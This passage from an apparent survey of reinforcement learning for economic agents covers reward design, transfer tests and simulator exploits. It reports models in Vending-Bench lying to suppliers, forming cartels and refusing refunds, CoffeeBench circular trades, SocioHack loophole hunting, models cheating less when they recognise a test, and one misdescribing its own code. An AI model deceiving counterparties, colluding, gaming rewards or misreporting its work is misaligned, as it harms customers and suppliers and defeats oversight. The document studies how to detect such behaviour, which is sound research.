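Using dollars as the reward caused trouble because a run that crashes counts as a loss of $65,000. For example, three runs might end at −$3,000, −$4,000 and −$5,000 while a fourth crashes. If the algorithm compares each run with the average of the other three, the run that lost $5,000 scores $19,000 above that average, although it was the worst of those that finished. The share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% during training with dollar rewards, but reached 94% with 0-or-1 rewards. However, the 0-or-1 reward treats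 a win by $1 the same as a win by $5,000.

The developers trained the model on four of the six simulated wholesalers and kept one aside for the final test. In that test, the average quarterly loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The model's behavior changed more clearly, with reversals of its decision to protect restaurants from short deliveries falling from about six a quarter to one. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one.

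Protecting customers more consistently also cost the trained model more money. Because it kept too little stock, it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the wholesaler that the developers used for tuning, it moved orders away from a failing supplier when another one could deliver within a day. At the test wholesaler, where the reliable alternatives needed two days, it ordered even more from the failing supplier. The change in delivery times was enough to make the model lose this skill, although both wholesalers ran on the same program.

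### Agent Bazaar and the meaning of its score

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) trains models to keep a market healthy as well as to trade in it. Its simulator has two markets. In "The Crash", five firms sell the same product, which costs them $1 a unit. Each firm sets a price and buys stock every day. About 30 customers arrive, and each compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves for good. Firms run by untrained models often undercut one another until they go bankrupt. When customers compared three firms each, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash failed, and the survivors charged more than three times the unit cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed.

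The other market, "The Lemon Market", has twelve buyers and twelve sellers of used cars. One dishonest owner controls several sellers, describes poor cars as good, and replaces any seller whose reputation falls too low. The buyers are language models that read the listings and decide whether to bid.

The team trained Qwen 3.5 9B in both markets, against opponents run by a fixed copy of the untrained model. The trained firms also had written instructions to keep prices above cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. In the car market, the reward weights detecting dishonest sellers at 0.4, the buyer's gain at 0.3 and market health at 0.3. The reward in The Crash is less clear, because Karten and colleagues define a firm's reward as its profit but elsewhere describe training on episodes scored by their own index, the Economic Alignment Score.

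That index averages four parts:

- Stability is high when few firms go bankrupt and prices move little.
- Integrity is high when buyers detect dishonest sellers and avoid them.
- Welfare is the market's survival rate.
- Profitability is the agents' profit.

Training raised the model's index from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of the 20 models tested. In The Crash, market survival rose from 21% to 87%. Even among competitors run by the untrained model, survival rose from 0% to 68%. The gain in the car market was small, with detection of dishonest sellers rising from 88% to 92% after ranging between 87% and 95% during training.

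The welfare part of the index doesn't measure what customers gain. If no firm fails, a market where five firms all charge $3 has the same stability and survival as one where they all charge $1.50, but higher profit. The index therefore scores the $3 market higher, even though its customers pay twice as much.

This matters for the trained firms, whose price settled near $2, or twice the unit cost. If 30 customers buy one unit each per day and the five firms share them equally, each firm sells six units and needs a price of about $1.33 to cover its unit costs and its $2 daily overhead. At $2, customers pay about $20 a day more than it takes to keep all five firms in business. They still do better than they would if one surviving firm charged $3.50, but an index that included consumer surplus might have favored a lower price.

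The comparison with larger models also needs care because training pushed the 9B model toward what the index measures, and the other models had no such training. The 9B model's opponents stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show how the trained firms would fare against rivals that learn to exploit a predictable $2 price.

### Different rivals teach different lessons

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by Tran and Yu (2026) shows how much the choice of rival matters. In its pricing game, two firms each have a unit cost of 1, and customers drift toward the firm with the lower price. The competitive equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Tran and Yu trained the very small model Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO against several rivals.

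A model trained against copies of itself learned to charge about 1.50 whatever the other firm did. One trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its price high, and one trained against a rival that repeatedly undercut it learned to match the cuts. When each of the last two models played a copy of itself, both pairs typically charged 2.00 and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit.

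Tran and Yu tested whether anything held those prices up by copying the running market and forcing one firm to cut its price by 10%. The model trained against the copying rival didn't react, so the cut was profitable. The model trained against the undercutting rival usually cut its price too, and in four of nine training runs the firm that cut first lost money by doing so. Prices and profits alone would not have revealed this difference. The same test would show whether the $2 price in Agent Bazaar depends on firms punishing one another.

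Another test multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which leaves the economics unchanged. The model trained against itself had learned to add a fixed amount, so it still added half a unit to its cost and charged about 10.50, far below the new equilibrium of 14.70. The model trained against the copying rival still charged twice its cost, so its rule carried over to the new scale.

Correctly rewarding a good action also can't teach it to a model that never tries it. A temporary price war would have stopped the rival's undercutting and earned more than matching its price cuts. In each run, the model tried a price war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities and never learned it. When the researchers forced a price war in one of every ten responses, the model learned it every time, though mostly for situations similar to those where they had forced it. The StoreBench model may have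 failed to learn pricing and restocking for a similar reason, since it rarely did either before training.

### Rewards for a simulated central bank

Dubey and colleagues want to train a language model on monetary and fiscal decisions, and their study is shaped by the same two obstacles, late rewards and untried actions. Their six economic models are a central-bank projection model, the Smets–Wouters model, a version of Smets–Wouters adapted to the pandemic, a smaller New Keynesian model, a model for estimating US output and inflation trends, and a real-business-cycle model.

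The program calculates the loss by summing the weighted squared distance from the targets over the forecast horizon. The reward at each turn depends on how much the loss has fallen since the previous turn, with penalties for large policy changes and invalid actions. An economy recovering by itself therefore produces positive rewards even if the model does nothing, while a good response to a worsening recession can receive a negative reward. Running a copy of the economy without intervention addresses this by showing how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

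The design includes a comparison of PPO and GRPO, tests with different horizons, and a test in models held out of training. Dubey and colleagues have not published results for any trained policy, and the tables for these results contain only placeholders. The study is therefore evidence about how to design such a reward, but it does not show whether training on it works.

Dubey and colleagues' measurements of hand-picked actions do show a problem with the reward. Interest-rate cuts made a simulated recession look worse, and raising rates when costs pushed up inflation increased the loss by 12%, from 2,664 to 2,996. In a simulated stagflation, a small rate increase lowered the loss slightly under weights that emphasize inflation, while an increase ten times as large raised it under the standard weights. They conclude that which option looks better can depend on the weights. But the size of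 the increase changed along with the weights, so these two results don't separate their effects.

A small invented example distinguishes them. Inflation is 4 percentage points above target and output is 1% below normal. Raising interest rates lowers output immediately but lowers inflation only gradually.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation gap, no action | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
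| Output gap, no action | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inflation gap, higher rate | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Output gap, higher rate | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

With equal weights on inflation and output and a horizon of two quarters, doing nothing has a loss of 34 and the rate increase has a loss of 43, so training would favor doing nothing. Over four quarters, the losses are 68 and 53, so training would favor the rate increase. It would also favor the rate increase over two quarters if inflation counted three times as much as output, because the losses would be 98 for doing nothing and 93 for the rate increase. The simulated economy is identical in all three cases. A longer horizon captures more of the benefits, but also more of the model's accumulated errors.

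### Written problems and language as an input

A much cheaper alternative is to train on economics questions with known answers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, built a 7-billion-parameter model called Recon this way. They collected 1,800 training questions on topics such as game theory, behavioral biases and economic logic. They first trained the model to imitate 868 correct solutions by a stronger model, then used GRPO to reward correct answers in the required format.

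The number of correct answers on 300 new questions rose from 145 to 179 after imitation and to 186 after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from copying solutions. Zhou and colleagues then had the model play simple economic games it had not trained on. It reached a Nash equilibrium in 69% of games against itself, up from 59%. Its win rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 49% to 56%, but with only 100 games per model, chance could produce that difference.

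A model can reach equilibrium without doing well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model reached the equilibrium every time, so both players defected and earned less than they would have by cooperating. In the game about two competing firms, the one closest to a real pricing decision, the equilibrium rate was 15% before training and 10% after. Questions with answer keys state all the relevant facts, so training on them avoids the problem of a wrong demand curve but can't teach a model to find out how customers behave.

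When no correct answer exists, a judge's ratings can serve as the reward. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-27B to advise businesses on raising their gross profit, based on their financial records, with ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 as the reward. This method needs no simulated customers, but it rewards advice that convinces the judge, so the developers also use the business records to estimate the advice's effect on profit.

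*InvEvolve* (2026) stays closer to simulation. It trains GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, to write rules for ordering stock. The model sees 100 days of demand, and the reported costs come from later days, so a rule can't succeed just by fitting the days the model has seen. This is a fair test as long as demand doesn't depend on earlier deliveries. That condition would fail in the wholesale simulation, where restaurants order less after a shortfall.

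LAMP, the system in *Think, Speak, Decide* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model but trains only a separate, much smaller network on the reward. It adds text to TaxAI, a simulated economy of households and a government. The language model, which has 72 billion parameters, writes news about the economy, reasons about each household's situation and drafts public statements for the household to send to others. The smaller network receives a numerical summary of this text along with the usual economic figures, and chooses how much each household works and saves.

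The households' total reward was 63.5% higher than with a learning system that saw only numbers, and 34% higher than with a language model that made the decisions alone. Ma and colleagues also tested the system in a slowdown and a crisis that were not part of training, and it still performed best. Compared with the best purely language-based method, it raised welfare by 14.8% in the stable economy, but households both consumed and worked less, so whether they are better off depends on how the formula weights free time against consumption. The language model writes the simulated news from the simulator's own statistics, whereas a real household can learn from the news about a planned tax change that current statistics don't show.

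### Evidence for transfer

The studies differ in how far from the training tasks they measured a gain.

| Study | Practiced tasks | New tasks or conditions, same simulator | Different simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoreBench | Reward 0.22 to 0.61 | Reward 0.136 to 0.373 | Not tested |
| Bansal and colleagues | Some runs beat the old run's profit | Steadier habits; profit gain uncertain | Not tested |
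| Agent Bazaar | Market survival 21% to 87% | Own index 0.47 to 0.79 in harder markets | Not tested |
| Tran and Yu | A different pricing rule for each rival | One rule fails after a change of currency, another survives | Not tested |
| Dubey and colleagues | No results yet | No results yet | Planned |
| Recon | Training questions only | 145 to 186 correct answers out of 300 | More equilibrium play in unfamiliar games; win rate unclear |
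| LAMP | Ahead of other methods | Still ahead in a slowdown and a crisis | Not tested |

Recon comes closest to a test in a different environment, but it trained on written questions and tested on short games with fixed payoffs, and neither contains an economy that develops over time. Researchers could already do a stricter test with the business simulations by freezing the trained StoreBench model and letting it run the online shop in MerchantBench, with the untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the comparison. That shop holds no stock, so a habit of letting shelves run empty would do no harm, while handling orders on time might still help. In E-Commerce Bench, similar products compete for the same customers, so the model would face a demand rule that wasn't in its training. If it beat the untrained model in both simulations, it would have learned something that doesn't depend on one team's assumptions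 about shoppers.

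## Experiments and tests in which agents exploit the simulator

A trained policy can earn a high reward in ways that would fail in a real economy, or that would work but harm other people. StoreBench's developers could stop all seven exploits in their audit by changing the program. Changing the program isn't always enough, since some exploits succeed because the simulator has no courts or regulators, and others because real rules have gaps.

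### Artifacts, missing penalties and real loopholes

Three invented cases from the drinks shop show the differences.

| Exploit | Example | In a real shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator artifact | Charging €1,000 for the one guaranteed sale | Nobody buys | Correct the program |
| Missing penalty | Selling expired drinks to simulated customers who never complain | Works until customers, inspectors or a court react | Simulate the reaction or forbid the act |
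| Real loophole | Switching to 0.49-liter bottles because a tax starts at 0.5 liters | Works and is legal | Change the reward or the tax |

A simulator artifact has no counterpart in a real economy, so the builder should correct the program. Until then, the agent learns a worthless policy, and a shop that followed it would sell nothing.

Correcting the demand curve doesn't stop the agent from selling expired drinks, because the simulated sales may be accurate. The program leaves out how customers and inspectors would react, and the builder has to add those reactions with realistic odds. Suppose selling an expired batch saves €50 and the fine is €2,000. The agent keeps selling if a simulated inspector catches one batch in a hundred, since the expected fine is €20, but stops if the inspector catches one in twenty, which raises the expected fine to €100. The builder can't get the true odds from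 records of past fines, because they leave out the shops that nobody caught. The builder can avoid estimating the odds by giving an episode the lowest possible reward whenever the program detects an expired sale, but training then also favors any way of selling expired drinks that the program fails to detect.

The simulator may be completely accurate in the case where the shop uses smaller bottles to reduce its tax. The reward then ranks policies by the profit they would earn in reality, and agents trained in a more accurate simulator would learn the same trick more reliably. Removing the trick from the program would make the simulated tax wrong. The builder can change what the reward measures, for example by subtracting the lost tax from the shop's profit, and lawmakers can change the tax.

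### Artifacts in simulated markets

In an early example, Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues (2021), in *ABIDES-Gym*, gave an agent four simulated hours to buy 20,000 shares in orders of 50 in the market simulator ABIDES. The reward compares the price paid with the starting price, so a reward near zero means that the agent bought at low cost. The average reward approached zero during training but sometimes jumped well above zero. Amrouni and colleagues attributed these jumps to rare unrealistic behavior of the simulated market, but they did not test whether the agent had learned to seek out such moments.

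Rare simulator errors can distort a score. Suppose 99 episodes have a reward of −2 and one episode with a market error has a reward of +200. The mean is then slightly above zero, so trading appears to break even although it almost always loses 2. The median is −2, so comparing it with the mean is an easy way to notice the problem.

In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in a neural order-book generator. They tested it with adversarial attacks, which are inputs chosen to make a network produce faulty output, and examined how strongly it depended on particular market features. They then used the results to build a more realistic and robust version.

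An agent in training could find the same weaknesses by trial and error. Suppose a generator raises the price whenever offers to buy outweigh offers to sell. An agent that owns shares could post large offers to buy, wait for the price to rise, sell its shares and cancel the offers. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal in the United States. It may be profitable in the simulator because the generator may overreact to offers, as the generators tested by Nigmatulin and colleagues overreacted to purchases, and because the simulator has no regulator. Correcting the overreaction would reduce the profit but probably not remove it, since real traders also react to the order book, so the builder would have to add a regulator too.

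### A simulated customer with predictable replies

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, observed an artifact that grew during training. Their tasks involve customer service for shops, airlines and telecom companies, not economic decisions, but the training has a similar structure. The agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model, and changes orders or bookings in a database. The reward depends on how closely the database matches the correct final state.

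The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, both times with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, to 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. The agent with the more predictable customer, at 0.1, earned higher rewards and learned faster.

They then gave both agents a standard set of test tasks. The agent from the low-variety run kept its high score throughout training when DeepSeek still played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 played the customer, its score on the retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With GPT-4.1, the score of the agent trained on more varied replies stayed stable or improved, and it ended higher than the other agent's.

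The agent trained with DeepSeek as its simulated customer, and its performance failed to transfer when GPT-4.1 took that role. A lenient grader can't explain the failure, because the reward came from an exact comparison of databases. Zeng and colleagues think the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable answers from DeepSeek. The scores fit that explanation but don't show which phrasings were responsible. Both customers were language models, so the experiment didn't measure performance with real people.

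Economies made of language models could have the same problem, because simulated people tend to vary too little. An agent that sets taxes might learn to word its announcements in a way that makes households simulated by one particular model work longer hours, and it would be rewarded as if the tax had caused the extra work. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several different language models as customers and varying the personas and interruptions. The only remedy they tested was more random wording, which doesn't change a simulated household's preferences.

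### Pricing policies fitted to one rival

A learning rival is also part of the simulator, and a policy can fit that rival too closely. The best-known case concerns collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two simple learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program kept a table of the total profit it expected from each price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table covered 225 combinations of previous prices. Tran and Yu later used a game with the same competitive and monopoly prices.

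The programs exchanged no messages and had no instructions to cooperate. To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues used

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the firms' average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ their profit in the competitive equilibrium and $\pi^M$ their profit if they jointly acted as a monopolist. A value of 0 means full competition and a value of 1 a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This punishment generally made the cut unprofitable, so the high prices did not come only from a failure to learn how to compete.

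Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* whether such collusive pricing policies keep working outside the setting where they were learned. Collusion consistently broke down and prices fell to competitive levels, because the programs had overfitted to the rivals they trained with. For example, a program whose training rival always charged 1.80 might treat a new rival's opening price of 1.70 as a breach of the arrangement and start a price war. A firm that had budgeted for the profit its program earned in simulation would lose most of the gain from collusion when it entered the market.

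Collusion survived when Eschenbaum and colleagues restricted the strategies that the programs could learn. With fewer options, the programs could not fit one rival's behavior as closely, much as interest-rate rules with few coefficients often transferred better between economic models. Firms might therefore make collusion last by coordinating the design of their pricing programs, so Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that competition authorities watch for such coordination.

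Later work disagrees about how general the breakdown is. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion can't be an equilibrium. They attribute the difference between real and apparent collusion to how, and how much, the programs explore. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices without first training them in the market. The models still reached prices above the competitive level, and harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. These models had no training partner to overfit to. Two of Tran and Yu's models kept their prices high against an unfamiliar partner, which is weaker evidence that high prices can arise without such overfitting.

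If high prices survive against unfamiliar rivals, the extra profit isn't an artifact. The right remedy then depends on the law. In the United States and the European Union, an agreement to fix prices is illegal, but firms that only watch and match one another's prices usually break no law. A simulator without a competition authority therefore lacks the penalty for agreeing on prices by email. Matching prices without an agreement may be a real loophole, and a simulator that punished it would be less accurate.

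### Vending-Bench 2

The best-documented examples of missing penalties come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year, with $500 to start. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The model is told that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

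In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record in the solo test, with an average balance of $11,182 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competing bids to pressure suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Opus 5 broke eleven agreements in the Arena, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times (2026). TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200.

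Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes one of these agreements. The models paid $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the price, and Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management answered every report with the same noncommittal sentence and never intervened.

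Real firms that agreed on a minimum price would risk prosecution, and a supplier who discovered an invented bid might stop dealing with the buyer. In the simulation, reports did not work as a deterrent because management did not act on them. Part of the episode may also be an artifact of the demand rule, since real tourists would be unlikely to all change machines to save one cent. If a builder added a competition authority but kept that rule, the simulator would still reward tiny price cuts far too much.

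Later models beat the record, some of them dishonestly. The table gives results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance, solo test | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
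| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels about thirty times |

The most profitable model was honest, so a high score doesn't require deception. But honest models don't always score well. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which earned much less than earlier Opus models and fell for fraudulent suppliers. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of lying, because the models also differ in skill.

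### What training on the balance would reinforce

Andon Labs uses Vending-Bench 2 as a test, but a developer could train on the same score. Suppose GRPO compares two runs that are identical except that one pays a customer a $3 refund. The run without the refund ends $3 ahead and gets more credit. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as factors in sales, but not how the operator treated earlier customers. If that treatment has no effect on sales, refunds only cost money. The signal from a single refund would be faint, though, since Opus 5's average balance has a margin of $2,094 in either direction.

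Lying to suppliers would give a stronger signal. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. If the agent bought 5,000 sodas a year, the lie would save it $1,750. A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice, so part of this gain probably exists because the simulated suppliers are too easy to fool. E-Commerce Bench limits that problem by using fixed rules for suppliers.

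Training could still increase agents' earnings substantially. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average. Some of the difference must come from better buying and pricing. But an agent that explores widely enough to find those improvements would also try many more kinds of misconduct, and a reward based on its balance would reinforce any that made money.

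Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) proposes that models become inclined to misconduct when their training rewards it, and that they then rationalize it because they don't want to see themselves as bad. Vending-Bench can't test this explanation because the models are already trained and the runs don't show which rewards shaped them. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding one for its account balance alone and the other for its balance minus the harm it does to suppliers and customers, and then compare how they behave in a different business.

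### Did the models know it was a simulation?

Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' researchers thought Opus 4.6 had fixed prices partly because it knew it was in a game. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that models' awareness of the simulation had become part of their business decisions. The test may therefore show how a model treats people it believes can't be harmed, which could differ from how it treats real customers. This doubt is one reason Andon Labs also gives models real businesses to run.

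Recognizing the test had the opposite effect on another model's profits. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from the paper about the test. It suspected a setup when a supplier went bankrupt, and it thought customer complaints were exam questions. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Some of its suspicions were correct, because the test's description mentions dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands.

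Fable 5.2 also recalled that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. A model that has learned the demand formula can exploit it. If the elasticity ε is constant, the model can estimate it from sales at two different prices, and the most profitable price is the unit cost times ε/(ε − 1). For a drink with a unit cost of $1 and an elasticity of 3, that price is $1.50. This shortcut could fail in a real shop, where demand may not follow such a formula. Fable 5.2's low rank suggests that it gained little from this knowledge, but training would give a model many chances to learn to use it.

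Other tests suggest that this awareness is common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which researchers look inside a model for signs that it treats a situation as a test. They connected such signs to a choice the model made in 32% of the transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% of those for Mythos 5.2. cheema's main complaint is that these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse. The figures also come from safety audits, so they can't be applied directly to a simulated year of selling drinks.

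During training, the model's beliefs matter less than which behavior is rewarded. If lying raises the balance, training makes lying more likely whether or not the model thinks the supplier is real. Its beliefs matter again after deployment, because it might have learned to lie only when it believes it is in a simulation, or to lie in business generally. Simulated scores can't distinguish the two.

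### Gaps in targets and written rules

The builder of Vending-Bench 2 could make misconduct unprofitable by adding the missing reactions. Other exploits work because the target itself is a poor measure, in real companies as well as simulated ones. One example comes from *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), in which six firms, each run by a language model, grow, roast and sell coffee over 90 simulated days. The standard goal is net income, but in one experiment the researchers also gave the two competing roasters a revenue target.

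Under this pressure, GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades. For example, one roaster might sell coffee to the other for $2,000 and then buy it back at the same price. Each firm would report $2,000 more revenue, but neither would have more money and no customer would have received any coffee. Real companies under pressure to meet targets have done this too, and auditors look for it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, while other rivals often accepted. A developer who had tested Astra only against Sonnet would have recorded proposals but no completed circular trades.

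Net income is harder to inflate this way because the program values leftover stock at recent market prices, ignoring trades between firms that have also traded in the opposite direction. Sugiura and colleagues say that this removes most of the profit from circular trades. A real company could also use a similar rule to improve how it measures performance for managers' bonuses.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied gaps in laws and regulations on a larger scale. Their test environment, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of rules. Of these, 32 are based on older versions of real regulations, from before authorities closed the loopholes in them. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the same loopholes into fictional worlds.

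The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO, to write plans that score well under the rules. The model's prompt contained the rules, the scoring criteria and any loopholes already closed during training, but no request to look for loopholes. A second language model translated each plan into actions from a fixed list and calculated the outcome. After each successful exploit, the program banned the loophole and training continued.

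The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, and 91% of the strategies it found matched a known one. The original model, given the same number of attempts, already found 54%, and 84% of its strategies matched, so training raised both figures by about seven percentage points. The model's pretraining data may have included some of the historical cases, but the planted and fictional loopholes help rule this out as the only explanation.

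Liu and colleagues checked whether the strategies exploited the rules or only the simulator. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of the translations from plans into actions. The trained model couldn't reliably predict which of two plans would score higher, which suggests that it had not learned what the simulator scores highly. This second check is weaker than it looks, because training can shift a model toward higher-scoring plans without enabling it to predict the scores.

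Banning a loophole often blocked only its obvious versions, and the search moved on to subtler ones. Stronger penalties slowed the search but didn't stop it. The same kind of search could help a government test a draft regulation for loopholes before adopting it, provided that humans review what it finds.

### How to detect an exploit

Developers can look for exploits by testing the agent in other simulators, running scripted agents designed to exploit the simulator, reviewing the agent's actions, and comparing its training reward with an independent score. Each method misses some exploits that another can find.

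A held-out simulator, such as GPT-4.1 in LOGIGEN, is most useful for finding artifacts, because a second team is unlikely to have made the same programming error. It is much less useful for finding missing penalties. If no available simulator has a competition authority, a policy that fixes prices can score well in all of them. A real loophole should also be profitable in every simulator that represents the rules correctly, so good transfer doesn't show that a policy is acceptable.

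Scripts take so little compute that a developer can run them after every change to the program. A script that does nothing can show whether the reward rises by itself. In CoffeeBench, a roaster that only waits loses $2,806, so inactivity isn't rewarded. StoreBench's exploiter tries known exploits. To find unknown ones, a developer can train an agent to break the simulator, as Coletta and colleagues did in a simpler form with their attacks. SocioHack suggests that training finds somewhat more exploits than repeated sampling does, though it also takes more compute.

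Human review can find missing penalties, because a reader knows that an invented bid is dishonest even when the simulator rewards it. But the runs are too long for people to read in full. A simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,000 hours to read the shortest of these runs. Reviewers need a program to select passages, and that program also makes mistakes. In SocioHack, the language model that matched strategies to known loopholes agreed with human judgment in 93 of 100 cases.

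Reviewers also need a rule for separating misconduct from error. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the text available to the model when it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows deliberate invention. Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. The rule avoids false accusations, but it misses lies that lack this evidence.

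A widening gap between the training reward and an independent score can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of. In LOGIGEN, the gap appeared when the agent's score with GPT-4.1 as the customer began to fall. A gap alone doesn't identify the cause, because an agent can also overfit to its practice tasks without exploiting anything. Zeng and colleagues ran the same test tasks with both the training customer and GPT-4.1, which showed that the change of customer caused the fall.

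The developer could then keep the version of the agent that scored highest with GPT-4.1. That score will slightly overstate the version's performance, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. A fair measurement requires a third customer that played no part in training or selection. The independent score must also include the harm in question. If it counts only profit, an agent that lies successfully will improve on both measures, and no gap will appear between them.

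All of these methods work less well on a model that recognizes tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that invites cheating, and the model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which had rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

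In other tasks, Fable 5.2 described its code as using different numbers from the ones it contained. The descriptions looked fine, so peralice at first suspected that the automatic graders had wrongly flagged honest solutions. A reviewer of a simulated business should therefore check an agent's reports against the simulator's record of orders, payments and prices. Some of those checks should use ordinary training episodes, in which nothing indicates to the model that someone is looking for misconduct.

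## Tests with people, live markets and real shops

A second simulator can share the first one's mistakes, so some researchers have tried simulation-trained policies on people playing for money. Others have given language models real trading accounts and real shops. Real customers and traders respond in these tests, so nobody has to write a demand curve. But the tests are slow, and researchers can't rerun the same morning in a shop with a different price.

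### The AI Economist's learning taxpayers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained a simulated government to tax four simulated workers. The workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with one another, and build houses for coins. They differ in skill, so a house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Coins raise a worker's reward, though each extra coin adds less, and labor lowers it. An episode has 1,000 steps and ten tax periods. At the start of each period the government sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the program divides the revenue equally among the workers.

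The government's score is productivity (all the coins the workers earn) times equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Suppose that without taxes the workers earn 1,000 coins and equality is 0.4, so the score is 400. If a tax cuts earnings to 800 but raises equality to 0.6, the score rises to 480.

The workers and the government learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. Early in training, the government tries random tax rates and may take most of what the workers earn, and workers who have barely learned to build then stop building. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes before adding the government. They capped tax rates at 10% and gradually raised the cap to 100%. They also gave the government a small bonus for varying its choices, so that it wouldn't settle too early on a poor tax schedule.

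The researchers compared the learned taxes with Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates rates from the distribution of incomes and how much incomes fall when taxes rise. They estimated that fall from the simulated workers' recent incomes. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the formula. Compared with no taxes, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, even though some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax bills. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, reports a 12% gain over the formula on the same score and an 8% gain on a measure of welfare that gives poorer workers more weight.

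Part of the 16% comes from the choice of score. The government was trained to maximize the product of equality and productivity, while the Saez formula maximizes a weighted sum of people's welfare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that in a simpler, one-step economy where the formula is optimal, the learned taxes matched it to within statistical noise. The match confirms that the training method can find the best taxes for simulated workers, but it doesn't test whether real workers respond the same way.

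### The same taxes with human workers

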